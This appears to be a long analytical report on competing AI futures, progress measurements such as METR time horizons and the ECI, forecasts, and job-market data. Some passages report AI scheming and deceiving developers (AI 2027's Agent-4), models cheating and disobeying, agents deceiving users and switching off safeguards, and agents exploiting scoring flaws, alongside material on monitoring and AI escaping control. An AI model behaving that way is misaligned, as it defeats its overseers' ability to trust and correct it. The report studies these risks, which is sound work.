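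Narayanan and Kapoor drew some of their evidence for slow adoption from about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. The AI Futures Project replies that cautious institutions had to buy and install that software, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking the hospital. In its view, the most aggressive adopters set the pace. This is a good objection to any claim that individuals will be slow to use AI, but a weaker one to the claim about organisations, because a hospital whose doctors consult chatbots has not yet changed how it admits, treats or bills anyone.

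*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more generally that Narayanan and Kapoor infer continuity with past technologies from AI's gradual effects, but those effects might be gradual only at first. Today's adoption figures can't settle the disagreement, because both views are compatible with a period of gradual change.

The AI Futures Project also thinks average adoption is the wrong thing to measure. Its argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. If AI companies can use AI to build much better AI, it matters little whether insurance companies still fill in forms by hand.

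### The case for a short passage

*AI 2027* describes a series of increasingly capable agents, each of which helps to build and align the next and may be less trustworthy than the last. Agent-4 is badly misaligned and deceives its developers to ensure that Agent-5 is even more misaligned. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the scenario as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

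A loop of AI self-improvement would face few obstacles in its early steps, because AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI and can adopt a new model the day it is ready. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years. It predicts that progress would be continuous but dangerously steep, rather than a sudden jump.

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every advance takes the same amount of work, the next generations take six months, three months and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months however many there are. But now suppose that each advance takes 2.4 times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes 20% longer than the one before, first about 14 months and then about 17. Progress slows down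 even though AI is doing all the research. (In the fast case, shortages of chips or electricity would eventually stop the intervals from shrinking.)

So automating AI research is not enough to end a middle future. The speed of research must also grow faster than its difficulty.

In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues assume that the middle period lasts because the technology reaches a limit, without any help from governments. By spring 2027 in their timeline, agents are reliable and can work for long periods, but their intelligence, or ability to solve difficult and novel problems, has nearly stopped rising. About 4% of people are still smarter than the best models. The models are smart enough for most office jobs, so unemployment climbs, but not for AI research, where they use vast amounts of computing power to make slight progress. Companies automate part of that research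 a year later, but it makes little difference because models can't get much smarter for a given amount of computation.

That limit now looks doubtful. In the scenario, the smartest humans keep their advantage in AI research and other frontier fields, but by late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same evidence weakens Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, which described language models as nowhere close to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Narayanan can still argue more narrowly that AI improves fastest where someone can check the answer. People can check a proof much more easily than they can judge whether a research programme was worth starting. The mathematical results therefore count heavily against a general ceiling on intelligence, but they leave open whether AI can direct a whole field of research.

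Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even if AI research speeds up enormously, the limits on what AI can do in the world lie mostly outside the laboratory. A new medicine needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of intelligence can predict the weather precisely a year ahead. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent systems could help remove some of these obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. They could both be right, but about different obstacles. AI could persuade a regulator to approve a trial more quickly, but it might still have to wait five years to see whether patients relapse.

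Both teams later signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth from year to year. If automated research does not accelerate progress, the argument that a middle future will be brief fails. If it does, whether a middle future lasts depends entirely on the outside limits.

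Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have become a little more cautious. In September 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026 Narayanan defended it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denies that self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence, partly because the term can mean anything from software that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work to replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. In *At a glance*, their list of essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" as early evidence from two case studies.

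### Control when the systems keep improving

The dispute over control follows from the dispute over speed. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, and says they might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level. It compares relying on them against superintelligence to relying on good passwords against a national spy agency. Even spy agencies, which have excellent computer security, worry that their own employees might work for the other side.

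*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) takes a position between the two. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, finds the chain of agents in *AI 2027* much more realistic than stories about one sudden leap, but thinks it has become less likely. He argues that today's models show "bounded misalignment". They cheat, cut corners and disobey, but their failures are still related to the task they were given. They do not generally pretend to work while pursuing a secret goal. While that is true, one model can monitor another with little danger that they will conspire, even if the monitor is the stronger model.

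Barak argues that if AI helps to build its successors, misalignment will probably either grow or shrink from one system to the next, because staying exactly the same would take an unlikely balance. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says they have yet to show this. The view that control can take many forms therefore depends on both good controls and misalignment staying bounded for as long as AI keeps improving. A description of current models can't establish that misalignment will stay bounded.

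### Decline without a takeover

A middle future could also end without superintelligence or a rogue system. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI weakens this need without anyone intending it.

People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. But these methods weaken too, because many work only if institutions depend on people. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government needs willing police officers to break up a peaceful protest. People would still have their votes, but the changes reinforce one another. Companies can spend their AI profits on influencing laws, and AI-generated media can influence what voters want. By the time people notice how much influence they have lost, they may lack the means to recover it.

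*A Medium Scenario* describes what this might look like. The economy grows by 20% a year while a quarter of the workforce is unemployed. An AI company that controls the dominant social network sells one presidential candidate highly effective personalised advertising, gives the rival advertising that fails for no clear reason, and ignores a court order to provide equal access. By 2035 ordinary Americans live fairly comfortably on a basic income, medicine is advancing three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, and only a third of people have even a nominal job. Ordinary people have no way of insisting on their income, which they receive because supporting them is cheap and because enough powerful people have moral limits.

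Barak makes the main democratic objection, which is that a permanent underclass is not tenable while a country keeps its democratic system. Voters in economic pain would force the government to respond, and fear or dislike of AI already unites American voters across party lines. Jedlička's point about political mobilisation, mentioned earlier, is similar. But Barak also explains how democracy might fail. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are meant to check. And a government could use AI officials to target its opponents, knowing that these officials would never leak, blow the whistle or resign. This is a clear example of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

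Others answer that people who lose their wages could still have influence through what they own. The Tool AI scenario from the Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, includes public funds that hold shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. Ownership is probably safer than a benefit that parliament can cut in any budget. But courts and governments must still enforce it, and a citizen with one vote among millions in a national fund has little say over what the companies do.

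The argument also assumes that AI replaces people rather than changing what they do. Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who direct a machine that does the heavy lifting. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. If this pattern continues, institutions will still need people. But Narayanan shares part of the worry, and calls a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. Narayanan hopes that policy will prevent this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and countries towards it.

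History offers only loose support for either side. Some governments that live off oil and need little tax from their citizens treat them badly. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive, at least for some decades, when a government stops depending on its citizens economically. Norway is not a full test of the theory, though, because it still needed Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army.

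### Disaster through confusion and pressure

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) presents a messier path to catastrophe than the accounts so far, which each have one main mechanism. It describes a period in which many things could go wrong, everyone knows it, and nobody can coordinate well enough to prevent all of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, typically pictures a catastrophe happening this way, but also considers it plausible that AI development goes very well.

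The story depends on a particular combination of circumstances. Developers can align AI well enough to make it a great strategic advantage, but do not know how to align superintelligence. The transition from that AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, so people have real influence over events but must act under severe time pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so none can slow down without losing its place. The armed forces and the companies each have partial control.

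Small failures are common in this world, and people get used to them. Agents regularly try to deceive their users or switch off safeguards, but developers keep using them because they are very good at coding. Then several dangers become serious at about the same time. A country might go to war because it fears a rival's lead, a terrorist group might release a new pathogen, a company or a government might seize power, or an AI system might escape control. Each decision along the way is understandable given the pressure on the person making it, and afterwards everyone blames someone else.

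Barak calls a similar future a "hot mess", and guesses that if the transition to highly capable AI goes wrong, it will go wrong in this way. In one illustration, job losses turn the public against AI, which slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models. From then on, only AI companies and security agencies use the best systems, and rumours spread about what those systems can do. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

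In Hobbhahn's account, the danger depends on AI going from transformative to superintelligent within about three years, so it largely disappears if the case for such a fast transition is wrong. Barak's account depends much less on that speed, because a rumoured advantage and a frightened government would be enough. A middle future could therefore end this way even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about self-improvement.

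A safety measure in Barak's illustration also makes matters worse. Withdrawing new models after an attack hides the most capable systems from the public and increases suspicion abroad. Barak describes a general tension between control and distribution. Measures against misuse tend to require more control, such as restricting access to models, while measures against concentrated power tend to require spreading AI widely so that no small group dominates.

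It is hard to say how much weight these stories deserve. Any one version is unlikely because it needs many steps to happen in order. The claim is that there are a great many versions, which is plausible, but they are almost impossible to count. Both writers point to the First World War, when one event in a tense system led to disaster. But the Cold War, which Hobbhahn also mentions, produced decades of similar tension without a nuclear war. Much depends on whether alarming but limited incidents lead people to fix things. The British government's scenarios and those from the Centre for Future Generations include futures in which this happens, whereas Hobbhahn assumes that people mostly learn to live with such incidents.

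### Middle paths chosen on purpose

The Foresight Institute asked what it would take to choose a middle future, whereas in all the arguments above its length is something that happens to people. For the institute's AI Pathways project, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios based on interviews with experts and several rounds of their feedback.

In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have limited ability to act by themselves. For example, a tool might propose a thousand candidate drugs and explain why it chose them, but chemists would order the materials and run the tests. Proponents hope such tools could deliver many of the benefits expected from more autonomous AI, with less danger of losing control.

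The other scenario is about "d/acc", which stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. People speed up the development of protective technologies and spread them widely, instead of relying on a central authority to hold back dangerous ones. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money from the grid in normal times and can disconnect from it in a blackout. Local farms supplement the main food supply. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it gives more of the work to communities and less to federal agencies.

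Both paths have difficulties. Almost all the experts interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term, but one of the people behind the project told a reader that they mostly saw it as an interim solution, which would keep open the option of building more autonomous AI when societies were better prepared. So even its supporters tend to regard this middle future as long but temporary. AI agents are also already in wide use, so Tool AI would require companies to give up products they are selling, and any company or country that refused could gain an advantage.

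The decentralised path avoids that problem because nobody has to stop anyone else, but it protects people unevenly. According to the scenario, rich communities could afford several days of backup power while poorer ones remained exposed, and a reader of the project's announcement objected that batteries are still far too expensive for days of storage. The path also does little about what happens inside AI companies. A town with its own electricity would cope better with a cyberattack, but it could not influence whether a laboratory let its AI design the next model. The *AI 2027* team has since proposed a chosen path that deals with this directly, an agreement between the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040.

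### What would count against each position

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that their worldview and that of *AI 2027* are hard to combine because each has its own assumptions about causes. But many of the positions can be true together. People could lose influence gradually during the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and a confused crisis could end a Tool AI future. Testing the premises one at a time is therefore more useful than picking a side. The observations below follow from the arguments, but their authors have not agreed to most of them as tests.

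| Position | Premise it depends on | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Limits outside the laboratory hold even if AI research speeds up | Whole industries reorganise around new AI abilities within two or three years |
| Short passage to superintelligence | Automated research speeds up faster than it gets harder | AI does nearly all AI research for several years, but progress does not accelerate |
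| Plateau, as in *A Medium Scenario* | AI cannot get much smarter than most people | AI outperforms the best researchers in several fields, including ones where answers are hard to check |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Labour's share of income falls steeply, but governments and courts serve ordinary people as well as before |
| Catastrophe through chaos | People get used to small failures, and rivals cannot coordinate | After a limited incident, competing companies or countries jointly hold back a valuable system |
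| Tool AI | Systems with limited autonomy deliver most of the benefits | Tools fall far behind agents in medicine, science and other work people care about |
| Decentralised defence | Protection spreads at least as fast as the means of attack | Cheap defences exist for years, but poorer communities still lack them |

An AI company could detect a lasting acceleration from its own research records within months, although outsiders might not hear about it until later. Conclusive evidence of gradual disempowerment would take many years to emerge, and if the theory is right, people would by then have less power to act on it. One smaller sign that might appear earlier is whether workers whom AI could replace can still win concessions by striking.

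## Measurements and forecasts of how fast AI is advancing

Much of the disagreement over how long a middle future could last is about how fast AI is advancing, which researchers now measure in several ways. They time the tasks that AI agents can complete, combine scores from many tests, give agents paid work, and check how well models predict text. AI improved quickly in 2026 by all these measures, but not all of them show progress speeding up.

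### Tasks, tests and freelance work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon measure that the OECD used in its scenarios. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' unreleased models were probably further ahead, at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate.

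The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and security that a computer can score, so a 12-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can do any 12-hour job. Because METR times people who are new to each task, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and a colleague who knew the project might need much less time.

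A model with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager could hand over a good deal of work if they knew which tasks were which, but would otherwise have to check everything.

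METR's time-horizon measure is also becoming less reliable. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Some agents also exploit flaws in the scoring. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

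The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 154 for the best model of November 2025. The best score therefore rose by roughly 20 points in a year. Epoch has changed its scoring method since November 2025, but this moved most strong models' scores by only about a point.

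A combined score is less sensitive to luck on any single test, but it hides uneven performance across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better. Also, going from 160 to 170 is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 150 to 160, because the spacing depends on the choice of tests and on Epoch's statistical assumptions.

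A model can also do well on tests without being a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures the share they complete at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

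This result is striking for anyone interested in jobs, but the index leaves out much of what permanent staff do. It covers freelance projects, which arrive with a brief and end with something to deliver, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice that a project is a bad idea. The best agent also still fails on most projects, so a client would need someone who can recognise the failures, which is the skill that the bank's loan officer lost.

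### Pretraining loss

The fourth measure concerns an earlier stage of development. Before developers teach a model to answer questions or write programs, they train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. This is pretraining, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the piece that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* pieces

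loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*).

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the company's internal figures for how well its models predict OpenAI's own code. According to the overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower loss means better prediction, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right continuation rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, a modest-looking gain in prediction that accompanied a much larger gain in ability.

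Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. That includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise solving problems and developers reward good results, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Closed models may differ, but a government that watched only loss could miss a great deal of progress.

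### Has progress sped up?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's 13-model dataset for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

AI as a whole is not improving seven times faster, since the ECI shows no matching break in its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch: models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem, and loss does not measure this. A model could therefore get much better at prediction without its finished answers improving as much.

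In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research all at once. On this account the company was catching up, and the line should flatten once the backlog is gone. Comparable figures from other companies would help test this. If their losses also began falling much faster in early 2026, OpenAI's backlog could not be the full explanation.

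The evidence for an earlier, smaller acceleration is better. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster later that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures. Progress stayed linear on the fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like these. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly in the skills that companies were training.

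### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company had its own models rate how far AI had led the work. Models can assess far more work than people could read, but they would inflate the result if they tend to overrate AI's contribution. If their bias stayed about the same, the trend is more informative than the level. As mentioned earlier, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the automation of more than half of AI research as a warning sign, and Anthropic's estimate for August is about halfway to that threshold.

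The share of research work that AI does differs from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, the project would take 74% of the original time, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be larger if AI also helped people with their part, and smaller if they had to spend time checking its work.

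The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, this implies researchers were more than twice as productive. But METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on one popular coding benchmark.

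The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

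The result depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternatives give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computation did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, one condition for a short middle future, that research speeds up faster than it gets harder, is not failing yet.

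Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different reading of the public scores. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply adopted the same technique later, in which case AI research assistants may have had little to do with the speedup. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025, but attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. If the cause was a one-time improvement in training, Anthropic's models should still be improving at the new, steady rate in 2027, whereas if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, that rate should keep rising.

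METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared, even though METR had extensive access.

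### The open-weight delay

The developer of a closed model can limit who uses a dangerous capability, but only until an open-weight model has the same capability. The delay between the closed model and its open-weight equivalent is therefore roughly the time that hospitals, banks and software companies have to prepare.

The delay between closed and open-weight models depends on how closely their scores must match. In April 2025 OpenAI's closed model o3 scored about 147 on the ECI, and three months later an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored about 145. Counting that as a match gives a delay of three months, but no open-weight model in Epoch's list had equalled o3 by the end of the year, more than eight months after its release. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones.

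Epoch's test of GLM 5.3, a widely available open-weight model, shows how little time that can leave. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 did this without human help for six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Such attacks previously took a lot of expertise or special access to an advanced closed model.

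Faster progress would shorten the delay before open-weight models match today's leading models, even if the gap in ability stayed the same. If open-weight models trail by ten ECI points and gain 15 points a year, they need eight months to catch up to that level. If they gain 30 points a year, they need only four. A hospital that takes six months to replace vulnerable software would finish in time in the first case but not in the second. Companies usually know what an unreleased model can do before the public does, so they could give defenders more time by warning them before release.

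### The 2030 scenarios by December 2026

The government scenarios published in 2026 described AI in 2030. Some of their assumptions were already out of date by December.

| Assumption for 2030 | Scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete 4-hour software tasks | OECD, "stalls" | Exceeded by early 2026 |
| Agents complete 2-day software tasks | OECD, "slows" | Matched or close |
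| Agents complete 24-day software tasks | OECD, "continues" | Not yet shown |
| AI does most remote work, including month-long projects | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Not matched: 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Open-weight models trail by about 18 months | Transformation Economy | The delay is shorter |
| Open-weight models nearly equal closed ones | Open Frontier | Not matched on general ability |

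The entry for two-day tasks involves some guesswork. Newsroom America reports that METR's original trend had time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in March 2026 would reach 48 hours in November, more than three years ahead of the OECD's "slows" scenario. The exact time horizon is uncertain because METR has difficulty measuring long tasks.

AI has exceeded expectations most in mathematics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November 2026 physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI system's proof of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. The Government Office for Science had defined its lowest capability score for 2030 as AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. AI may have reached that minimum within months, at least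 in mathematics.

The comparison weakens the slower scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, only in their assumption that AI itself improves slowly. They also contain assumptions about investment, adoption and employment, and a proof in particle physics is not evidence about whether firms reorganise. A planner could, for instance, keep Slow Burn's market crash while assuming much more capable AI.

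### Forecasts and their record

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably exist in 2027. This roughly means AI so capable that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

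They used several methods, with these results for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising research | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI staff think AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's existing model that match METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress | February 2027 (median) |

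The results are not independent, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. Two of them use Anthropic's internal data or METR's estimates from it, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. If nostalgebraist is right about that acceleration, several of the dates would move back together. Extending the trend in research taste is also risky because models were weakest at judgement on METR's new tasks.

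The group's recent record is another reason for caution. It calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. These forecasts were all too low, but the newest one could still be wrong, because people who have just been surprised by fast progress can overcorrect.

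Forecasts also differ because people forecast different things. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI would automate 99% of AI research around 2032. A company might dismiss its human researchers before reaching 99%, or keep a few for legal reasons after passing it, so some of the gap between the 2027 and 2032 forecasts may come from different definitions.

In a Delphi study of European policy, 81% of participants thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace regulators. Delphi studies survey experts in several rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing the group's. The result shows that worry about governance lag extends well beyond the AI companies, but it doesn't show how long the lag will be or whether it will do serious harm. Agreement among experts also doesn't make a prediction reliable if they all rely on the same few public measurements.

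Some of the disagreement will remain even if the measurements improve. Past trends cannot be used to predict whether AI will keep improving at work that can't be graded automatically, because such work provides less material for training and fewer results to measure. The trends also depend on inputs that may change, such as computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. AI could compensate for this slowdown by making research more efficient, but it has led too little research so far to estimate by how much.

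Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though they argue that companies urgently should. If companies did slow down, a superhuman researcher might not arrive in 2027, and the missed date alone wouldn't show whether the forecast had been wrong.

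## Observed disruption to jobs and security, and policies to absorb it

Data on how AI affects people's health, jobs and security are less complete than data on how it performs in tests. By late 2026, though, the data on its effects showed benefits and disruption occurring together, as one would expect in a middle future.

One of the clearest benefits is in medical diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The emergency results matter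 more for most patients, because few have a disease unusual enough to appear in a medical journal. The study involved no real patients, so it can't show how many people would recover sooner if hospitals used the system.

### Missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reports in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the two groups point to AI as a possible cause.

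The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs depends on how many jobs there would have been if the old trend had continued, and small changes in the assumed trend change the estimate a lot. If there were 40 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020, assuming growth of 1.5% a year instead of 1% would raise the number expected by late 2026 by nearly 1.5 million, about as much as the entire shortfall.

Even a real shortfall could have causes other than AI. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes job losses in finance, information and professional services since late 2022 to causes including automation and the correction of pandemic-era overhiring. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly have started the job losses, though it may have prolonged them.

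Call centres should be an easier case, because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

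But the Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the *Straits Times* article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both figures could be right. If a company closes a call centre with 1,000 staff in Ohio and opens one with 700 in Manila, worldwide employment falls while Philippine employment rises. The company may save some money through better software, but it also saves through cheaper labour. The Philippine figure also covers other outsourced office work, so call centre jobs might have fallen even though the total rose.

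To isolate the effect of AI, researchers compare workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work with workers in other occupations, before and after chatbots arrived. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) applied this method to US payroll records. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for shocks to individual firms.

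Massenkoff and McCrory's 2026 Anthropic study, *Labor market impacts*, measured exposure to AI partly by what people used Anthropic's models for at work. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, but this result was barely statistically significant.

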